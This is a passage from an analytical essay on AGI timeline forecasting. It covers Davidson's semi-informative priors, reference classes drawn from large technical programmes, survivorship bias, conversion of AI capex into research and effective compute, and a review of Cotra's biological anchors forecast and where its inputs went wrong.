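Davidson combines these by judgement. He favours a first-year chance of AGI between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300 or perhaps a little more. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his best guess for this first-year chance as 4%, but the first-year figure is 0.33%, and 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that it implies before he allows for the faster growth in researchers and computation. His central estimate of 8% includes that growth.

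### Programmes with large budgets and a stated goal

None of these classes is defined by how much was spent, so a forecaster who starts from AI spending might prefer to ask how often people succeed when they spend heavily on a stated technical goal. Five well-known programmes give a rough idea. The costs below are approximate because they depend on the price index and on which budgets one includes.

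| Programme | Cost in today's money | Peak yearly share of GDP | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $30–35 billion | 0.4% | 3 years, 1942–45 | Atomic bombs |
| Apollo | $200–260 billion | 0.4% | 8 years, 1961–69 | Moon landing |
| Controlled fusion (US magnetic fusion only) | $40–50 billion | 0.01% | About 75 years so far | No power station |
| US war on cancer (National Cancer Institute only) | About $300 billion | 0.04% | 55 years so far | Lower death rates, no general cure |
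| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | Under $1 billion | 0.002% of Japan's GDP | About 10 years from 1982 | Parallel computers, but not the intelligent machines promised |

The programmes also differed in how well people understood the problem at the start. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by 1941 British scientists had calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the right uranium. Nobody knew the best way to produce the material, so the Manhattan Project paid for several methods at once. Apollo's engineers faced hard problems with engines, guidance and docking, but they could calculate how fast a spacecraft had to travel and roughly how much fuel it would need.

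Fusion researchers knew the reaction they wanted, since it powers the Sun, but had little idea how unstable hot plasma would be in a magnetic field. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. When the United States expanded cancer research in 1971, biologists had not yet found that normal human cells carry genes that can cause cancer when altered. The Fifth Generation project planned computers that would reason, translate and converse. Its designers expected to achieve this with logic programming on parallel hardware, and built fast machines of that kind without knowing what understanding language would require.

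Peak spending as a share of GDP separates the successes from the failures. Apollo and the atomic bomb both reached 0.4%, while the other three programmes stayed at about a tenth of that or less. Total spending does not separate them, since the war on cancer has cost more than Apollo and fusion has cost more than the atomic bomb. But prior understanding separates them as well as peak spending does, because Apollo and the atomic bomb were also the only two programmes whose planners could estimate what success required.

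Supporters of fusion can reasonably argue that a lack of money held it back. The smallest budget in a 1976 US government plan for fusion was not expected to produce a working reactor at all, and later spending mostly fell below even that level. Cancer is a better example of a field held back by a lack of understanding. When President Nixon asked for more research money in 1971, he compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. But cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes, and a larger budget could not have bought a cure that depended on biology nobody had discovered.

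Understanding of the problem seems the better explanation, because it also helps explain the spending. Governments are more willing to spend 0.4% of GDP on a project in a single year if experts can describe what the money will buy. If so, large budgets are partly a result of good prospects, and a poorly understood problem would be less likely to be solved with the same budget.

The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about AI. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is over 2% of US GDP, several times Apollo's peak share, although much of it will serve existing customers. Judged by spending, AI belongs with the successes, but it looks more like fusion or cancer research because nobody can say what AGI requires. The railway and telecoms booms were closer to AI in scale, but their investors were mostly building more of something that already worked.

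Five cases are too few to settle the question. There are ten ways to choose two programmes out of five, so a measure with no connection to success has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the two successes on top. Someone who tries four unrelated measures has about a 1 in 3 chance of finding at least one that does so. It is also easier to call a problem well understood once someone has solved it. A forecaster who listened to Bhabha in 1955 might have classed fusion as well understood, as we now class Apollo.

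The success rate is very uncertain. If every success rate were equally likely beforehand, two successes in five would leave a 90% range from 15% to 73%. The count of two also depends on how success is defined. US cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since 1991, and in 2022 a fusion experiment released more energy than its lasers delivered to the target. A forecaster who counted substantial progress as success would record more than two successes, but partial progress does not meet the definition of AGI.

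### Survivorship bias

*Survivorship bias* arises when success affects which cases people remember or record. This bias is harder to correct for ambitious technologies than for mathematical conjectures, because nobody keeps a complete list of what scientists hoped but failed to do.

Davidson's cut by a factor of three allows for these missing failures, and the dates on his list show roughly how many it implies. Of the ten entries in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, eight took less than a century. If those ten were the whole record, the chance of success within 100 years would be 80%. For the chance to be his 25%, the list would have to omit about 22 comparable efforts that had each failed for a century, or roughly two for every success. That ratio is believable, but so are ratios of one and five, which would give chances of 40% and 13%.

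He gives two reasons why the correction need not be larger. The first is that people rarely sustain a hopeless effort for long, so a field that has lasted for decades is probably not hopeless. The second is that experts believe AGI is feasible. The first reason is not very strong. Alchemists tried to make gold for centuries, and fusion research has lasted 75 years because it has made real but insufficient progress. AI funding itself has collapsed and recovered. People can continue to find a goal worth pursuing even when it is still very far away.

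Survivorship bias affects the expensive programmes too. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they worked. The United States also spent 15 years and about $1 billion, at the prices of the time, trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling the programme in 1961. In the decade from 1983, it spent around $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced the promised shield against nuclear missiles. Adding these two lowers the success rate from two in five to two in seven. Adding the Human Genome Project and the COVID-19 vaccine programme instead would raise it to four in seven. Both lists look reasonable, so anyone who knows the outcomes can choose the one that supports her view.

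The remedy is to choose the cases before learning how they turned out. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important during the twentieth century, and checking whether his method would have given them well-calibrated probabilities. He also proposes listing ambitious predictions made from 1850 to 1920. Newspaper editors in 1920 could not have favoured predictions because they came true, although they may have favoured those that sounded exciting. He left both projects as future work, so his method has not yet been tested in this way.

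### The reference class problem

Even with better records, a forecaster would still have to choose a reference class. AGI is a goal of a serious research field, a possible transformation of society and an object of record spending. Each description groups it with different past cases, and nothing about AGI shows which group is right, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

Alan Hájek, a philosopher who also reviewed Davidson's report, has argued that the reference class problem affects every main interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, it makes sense to ask for the chance of AGI given that a serious field is trying to build it, or given that companies are spending 2% of GDP. The answers may differ, so a forecaster needs to say what she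 is taking as given.

One traditional rule is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For AGI, any class that is narrow enough has too few cases. The class of expensive technical programmes has two successes in five cases, and the class of expensive programmes whose difficulty nobody understood at the start has none in three. Narrowing further to programmes that aimed at human-like reasoning in computers leaves only the Fifth Generation project, and a single failure is very weak evidence for a forecast.

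Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including the time from a technology's first conception to its realisation, and what he calls "crazy-hard ancient ambitions". His examples are immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. He did not work out what these classes imply, but as a rough estimate, achieving one of the six ambitions in, say, 2,500 years corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1/12,500. At the other extreme are the expensive programmes, where two successes in five within ten years correspond to a first-year chance of 1/16.

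| Class, with AI's clock starting in 1956 | First-year chance | Chance of AGI, 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient ambitions | 1/12,500 | 0.1% |
| Transformative technologies, all years counted equally | 1/5000 | 0.3% |
| Ambitious technologies, Davidson's central figure | 1/300 | 4% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% |
| Expensive programmes | 1/16 | 17% |

The lowest figures are the easiest to criticise because they give a year of wishing in antiquity the same weight as a year of modern research. The highest figure rests on five cases chosen partly for their fame. But the figures still vary widely without these extremes, and Epoch AI is right that the choice of classes is one of the most important parts of Davidson's framework.

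The choice of reference class also affects when to start counting failures. If AI has been the same kind of project since 1956, the record of expensive programmes implies about a 10% chance of success in the ten years after 2026. If the expensive programme began only in 2023, it has gone four years without success instead of 70, and the chance rises to about 34%. Anyone who compares AI with Apollo because of its present budget should consider the later start date, since AI had nothing like that budget for most of its history. Five cases are also too few to give much support to either estimate.

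### Using several classes at once

Davidson addresses the problem by deliberately including both classes that suggest high probabilities and classes that suggest low ones. A forecaster who does this should weight complete forecasts, then adjust the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. For example, she might be undecided between his optimistic 1/50 and his floor of 1/3000, and in 1956 would have given them equal weight.

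A forecaster might start by giving equal weight to an optimistic view, in which the chance of AGI in the first year of research was 1/50, and a pessimistic view, in which it was 1/3000. By the end of 2020, 64 years of research had not produced AGI. The chance of this was 43% under the optimistic view and 98% under the pessimistic view, so her weights shift from 50:50 to about 31:69. The optimistic view gives a 12.4% chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036, and the pessimistic view gives 0.5%. With the new weights, the average is 4.2%, the same as Davidson's result from a first-year chance of 1/300 alone. With equal weights, it would have been 6.5%. If she had instead averaged the two first-year chances at the start and used the result as a single estimate, she would have arrived at about 9%, because she would have treated two conflicting views as one fairly optimistic view.

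A forecaster should also revise her estimate more readily when reference classes disagree. In Davidson's framework, the fewer *virtual successes* she assumes, the faster failures lower her estimated chance of success. Davidson credits Hájek and Jeremy Strasser with connecting this setting to reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were about equally difficult, she could be more confident in her initial estimate and use more virtual successes. Since AGI is loosely connected to several classes that vary widely, she should use fewer. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-year chance of 1/300, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%, so the choice of reference class matters much more than the number of virtual successes.

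She can also use the record to set *a*, the shape parameter of the Pareto prior. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical growth in the number of researchers, and at that rate total effort grows tenfold in about 55 years. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, then after 70 years without success the chance over the next 55 years of ordinary growth is 13%, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.06. His preferred range for the first-year chance, 1/1000 to 1/100, corresponds to an *a* of 0.02 to 0.12. These values assume that effort is measured in researcher-years, so to apply them to money or computation, she must first decide how much of either counts as the same increase in effort.

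## Converting spending into compute

Before applying a prior to AI spending, a forecaster has to decide what the money buys. The usual answer is computation, or *compute*, measured by the number of arithmetic operations performed (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). Most of a technology company's capital budget does not go toward training new models. Some of it pays for land and buildings, and many of the chips are used to serve customers. Most of the compute left for research goes to experiments, and only a small part goes to the final training of well-known models.

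### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, by the Financial Times's count. After their first-quarter results in 2026, the same newspaper put their plans for the year at about $725 billion. Fitzgerald tracks how the plans changed:

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
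|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Other counts differ slightly. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the 2026 total close to $750 billion and the third quarter at $207 billion, compared with Fitzgerald's $210 billion. The quarterly gap comes almost entirely from Amazon, whose finance leases Fitzgerald includes. A forecaster can ignore such differences, because the gap between $720 billion and $750 billion is less than 0.02 of an order of magnitude, while the rise from $410 billion to $730 billion is 0.25.

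What the total includes matters more. Business Standard describes all of it as AI-related, but Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, and not every server runs AI. The four-company total also leaves out large buyers. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

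Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, other companies' products and uses such as recommending videos.

### Prices, long-lived assets and promises

Capex can grow faster than the compute it buys. If a company's budget grows by 78% while the price of chips and memory of the same performance rises by 20%, the company can buy only 48% more equipment.

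Long-lived assets create a different problem, because this year's compute comes from several years of purchases. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. If a company has raised its server spending by 78% every year and each server lasts six years, this year's purchases make up about 45% of the servers in use, measured by cost. If its spending then stopped growing, the total cost of the servers in use would still increase 2.7-fold over the next five years, as large new purchases replaced small old ones. Capex therefore grows faster than compute just after spending jumps, and more slowly just after spending levels off.

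Chips also arrive late. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were slow to deliver capacity. Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

Announced totals are even harder to interpret. After Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public, news outlets published different totals for its compute contracts. Forlini (2026) reports one in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gets $782–807 billion by adding the deals named in the filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that Anthropic redacted its own total, that the published estimates mix contracts with different terms, and that some of the spending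 will come after 2030.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, runs into 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic has also committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion to use Google's chips. Google pays for those chips out of its own capital budget, so a forecaster who adds Anthropic's commitments to Google's capex counts some hardware twice.

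Capex can also leave out future compute. Meta will own only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the facilities from 2028 and 2029. Most of that $41 billion may never appear in Meta's capex.

### Research, training and serving customers

The best-documented split of compute spending between training, research and *inference* (running finished models, mostly for customers) is OpenAI's for 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. These gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, bringing the total for research and training to $5 billion. These are rental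 bills for a year's use of other companies' hardware, so a forecaster should not add them to the owners' capex. The figures relied on projections for the last months of the year, and they probably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch then estimated what OpenAI had spent on the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rent per chip ($1.50 to $3). For most of the others, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into dollars. The estimates for all the final runs totaled about $500 million, a tenth of the research and training budget and about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

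*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the filings of two much smaller Chinese developers that had sold shares in Hong Kong to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Final runs took 23% of the research and training budget at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data and models the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, but the data don't suggest that final runs are most of the cost at any developer.

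The split between research and customers is less stable:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | About the same | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |

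The OpenAI share for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The first Anthropic row comes from Epoch AI and the second from Tom's Hardware estimates, which include Anthropic's internal use of Claude in research. The two companies' research shares moved in opposite directions, so forecasters have little basis for assuming a steady trend. The research share is lower across all users of AI chips. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, estimates that inference accounts for roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

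As a rough illustration, suppose that $60 of every $100 of capex buys AI servers and that the leading developers use 45% of that server capacity. If 55% of their share goes to research and training, and a tenth of that goes to final training runs, then those runs account for about $1.50 of the $100.

### From dollars to operations

Denain and Wu convert between operations and money with a formula:

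cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The number of operations a dollar buys is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour and by utilisation, then divided by the chip's hourly price. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. For the Nvidia H800, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, they assume utilisation of 15–35% in ordinary training and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. A dollar then buys between 1.8 × 10^17 and 8.3 × 10^17 operations, nearly a fivefold range.

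As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate for a single training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's model Grok 4. The run would have cost $600 million at the lowest of these rates and $2.8 billion at the highest. Epoch's own estimate was around $500 million, so xAI probably did somewhat better than even the favourable assumptions. This uncertainty is a good reason to work with growth in compute rather than its level wherever possible, because an error in utilisation that applies equally to this year and next cancels out when the forecaster divides one year's compute by the other's.

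Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch figures that Heffernan reports. He also cites Epoch's breakdown for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of chips 1.4-fold. These give combined growth of only about 3.6-fold a year because they cover a longer period and are rounded.

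AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, again by Epoch's estimate, a rate that gives a tenfold gain in just under six years. At that rate, if the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, the cost of that run has to rise about 3.4-fold a year. The four companies' capex rose only 1.8-fold in 2026. Developers can make the largest run grow faster than the budget for a while by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer, but they can't do either indefinitely.

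*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) did the same calculation when the compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold a year. Carey assumed that hardware prices were falling tenfold every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, the cost would have reached $200 billion within five or six years. Carey concluded that the trend would have to end. It did end, and seven years later Grok 4 cost about a four-hundredth of that sum.

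### When spending rises and the largest run does not

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very probably trained GPT-5 with less compute. Developers had usually put about 100 times as much compute into *pre-training*, where a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, as into *post-training*, which later shapes how it behaves. From late 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model trained with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one trained earlier with $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

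OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI held back because doing so would have required many more experiments and much more specialised training data, and because competitors were close behind.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's budget for research and training compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Allowing for the yearly improvement in chips, that is about 2.7 times as much compute. Epoch's estimates of OpenAI's hardware imply a similar increase. OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, and if the research share fell from 74% to 50%, research capacity roughly tripled. A forecaster who tracked only OpenAI's largest training run would have recorded no progress in a year when research compute grew by almost half an order of magnitude.

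Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, and the company apparently did. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. It doesn't give the number of operations, but if the chips were Nvidia GB200s running at 30–40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the run used between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. That would be more than Grok 4 used, but less than the 3 × 10^27 or more that fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have reached by then. The comparison is rough because lower-precision arithmetic could double the Astra figure, and another company may have trained a larger model without publishing the details.

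### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses ten times as many operations as in 2024, and each does the work of three 2024 operations, effective compute has risen thirtyfold.

Estimates of the gain vary widely:

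- **About 1.7-fold a year.** Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years.
- **About 2.8-fold a year.** Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved every eight months or so. Their 95% range ran from five months to 14, or from 5.3-fold a year down to 1.8-fold.
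- **About 1.5-fold a year.** Some sceptics think that only gains of this size continue to add up over many orders of magnitude, because many improvements help with particular tasks or at particular sizes and then stop mattering.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains that Ho's group had found by adding and removing individual innovations in small models. They could explain less than a hundredfold improvement out of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the remainder seemed to come from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If so, part of the apparent progress in algorithms depended on larger budgets, and a forecaster who extrapolates algorithmic progress and spending separately may be treating one trend as two.

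"The same performance" is also unclear when a method helps some tasks more than others. The rough tenfold saving from reasoning methods depends on the test used. For AGI, what matters is the saving on whichever tasks turn out to be hardest, and nobody has measured that.

### A tenfold rise in capex, step by step

If the four companies' yearly capex kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would increase tenfold between 2025 and 2029, to about $4 trillion. This projection does not consider whether they could find the money, power and chips.

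In the central case, the share of capex that buys AI chips rises from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2. Serving customers takes up a larger share of those chips, so the share left for research and training falls from 50% to 40%, a factor of 0.8. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a factor of 4.9 over four years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, or six times in four years, for a factor of 64.

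In the low case, the share spent on chips does not increase, the research share halves, hardware prices fall tenfold in 12 years and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year. In the high case, the chip share reaches 70%, the research share holds steady, hardware prices fall tenfold in four years and better algorithms halve the compute needed every five months.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
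| Yearly capex | ×10 | ×10 | ×10 |
| Share spent on AI chips | ×1 | ×1.2 | ×1.4 |
| Share of chip use for research and training | ×0.5 | ×0.8 | ×1 |
| Operations per dollar | ×2.2 | ×4.9 | ×10 |
| Research compute | ×11 | ×47 | ×140 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | ×5.1 | ×64 | ×780 |
| Effective compute | ×55 | ×3,000 | ×110,000 |
| Orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The calculation assumes that spending rises steadily, so that the stock of chips in use grows in step with yearly purchases. If the companies made the whole increase in the fourth year, most of the new chips would not yet be running. The calculation also assumes that the largest run keeps the same share of research compute. If that share fell from 10% to 5%, effective compute for the largest run would rise by 3.2 instead of 3.5 orders of magnitude in the central case.

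Only one of the 3.5 orders of magnitude comes from the larger budget. With flat capex and every other assumption unchanged, effective compute would still rise by 2.5 orders of magnitude. Spending therefore accounts for only part of the progress that happens while it grows, though probably a larger part than this calculation suggests. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and with a tenth of the chips they would run fewer of them.

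### Which input to count

The size of the largest training run is the natural input for someone who thinks current methods would produce AGI at a large enough scale. Outsiders can estimate it fairly easily, and it fits the idea that a single model has to cross a threshold. Its weakness is that developers can make better models without larger runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Total research compute is a suitable measure if people still have to discover how to build AGI. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. The developers of the first AGI will have no such model to copy, so they will have to pay for the failed experiments too. Total research compute therefore seems the better default for forecasting when AGI first arrives. But adding up the compute of rival companies overstates how much they have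 explored, because they keep their results secret and repeat one another's experiments. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer operations.

The formulas for a problem of unknown difficulty compare all the effort so far with all the effort by some later date, so the most direct input is cumulative research compute, the total ever used. While growth is fast, yearly and cumulative compute give nearly the same forecast. If research compute grows fourfold a year, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of the total, and the total also grows fourfold. If growth then stops, the cumulative total still rises by 75% in the first flat year, about a quarter of an order of magnitude, while the yearly figure does not change. A forecaster who counts only the largest run would give that year no chance of producing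 AGI, which is too low if people are still running new experiments.

The choice of unit can also produce a large error. Under a Pareto prior with a = 0.1, the central case's tenfold rise in spending gives a 21% chance of success if effort is measured in dollars. The same spending gives 32% if effort is measured in research compute, which rises 47-fold, and 55% if it is measured in effective compute.

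The mistake is to keep a at 0.1 while changing the unit from dollars to effective compute. Suppose that, in the past, every tenfold rise in spending came with 3.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. A forecaster who trusts the 21% for dollars should then divide a by 3.5 for effective compute, which gives about 0.03 and returns the chance of success to 21%. Converting spending into compute changes her answer only if a dollar will buy more or less progress than it used to, or if she has separate evidence about how much compute AGI needs. For example, if algorithms improved at half their previous rate on a logarithmic scale, the tenfold rise in capex would yield 2.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of 3.5, and the chance of success would fall from 21% to 16%.

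## Narrowing the difficulty with compute estimates and observed progress

Based on the history of other hard problems alone, the difficulty of AGI could fall anywhere in a range spanning many orders of magnitude. A forecaster can narrow that range by estimating how much compute AGI needs and by measuring how far AI has already come. The best-known compute estimates start from the human brain. People who use this evidence still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently and partly because nobody knows how much more progress it requires.

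### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, which became the most influential forecast of this kind. Instead of AGI, she forecast a transformative model, a single trained model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train one with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much.

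For the first question, Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation that went into it. The estimate depends on what one counts, so she used several "anchors". Scott Alexander goes through the arithmetic in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of her report.

The smallest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up, for a total of about 10^24 operations. Cotra raised her median to about 10^28 because developers had nearly reached 10^24 by 2020 without producing anything transformative, and because human designs usually work less efficiently than nature's.

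The largest anchor is evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. If 10^20 of them were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm (10^5 operations a second), the total is 10^41 operations.

Three anchors in between start from the brain's computing speed. Cotra assumed a model that performs 10^16 operations a second, ten times as many as the brain, and estimated that training it would take 10^30 operations multiplied by the *horizon length*, the amount of experience, in seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. The horizon might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra did not know which was right for a transformative model, so she gave each anchor a different range: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the second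 range is about nine hours, or 10^4.5 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^34 operations.

The last anchor assumes a model with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but with a long horizon.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
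| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are too low | – | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI and the weights from Alexander. Epoch AI swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

For the second question, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years.

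By 2050 these trends would allow a run costing about $500 billion. A dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and would buy about 4,000 times as many by then, so the run would perform 2 × 10^32 operations. Algorithms would also be about 4,000 times as efficient, which makes the run equivalent to nearly 10^36 operations with 2020 methods. That is more than the medians of four anchors, which together have 65% of the weight. Cotra's full calculation treats each anchor as a wide range and gives a chance of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

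### What happened to the forecast

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and by 2026 even that looked late to many people in the field. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander went through her inputs to find out why. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Davidson, who had built on her model.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Together they imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 operations, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26.

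Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at three times. Over five years, her rate gives about a fourfold gain and his gives a 243-fold gain. She relied mainly on OpenAI's AlexNet study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no program can yet do. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

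The rough calculation in the table shows how much this one input mattered. It keeps the target at the equivalent of 10^36 operations, because Cotra's trends reach that level around 2050, and changes only the inputs.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the largest run reaches the target |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Algorithms halve the compute needed every 16 months, as in her main source | 2042 |
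| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2034 |
| The same, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes 16 of the 18 years. But the calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress and assumes the threefold rate applies to whatever AGI turns out to need. A forecaster who believes the lower estimates of algorithmic progress should expect later dates.

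Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 may be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same figure for the observed growth in physical compute, and Cotra's long-run rates multiply to growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

Crox also reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when he enters the new data. In his calculation, faster growth in compute and algorithms explains only part of that change, moving full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the progress still needed. He concedes that this estimate is hard to support with data.

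Alexander finds that dropping the odd-looking anchors and keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this reflects good method or luck.

The forecast was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as what Alexander now considers the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress. Alexander's own test in 2022 did not reveal the problem. He changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only to about 2065, partly because he assumed faster algorithmic progress but less favourable spending and chip prices. Changing one input at a time would have shown which one mattered.

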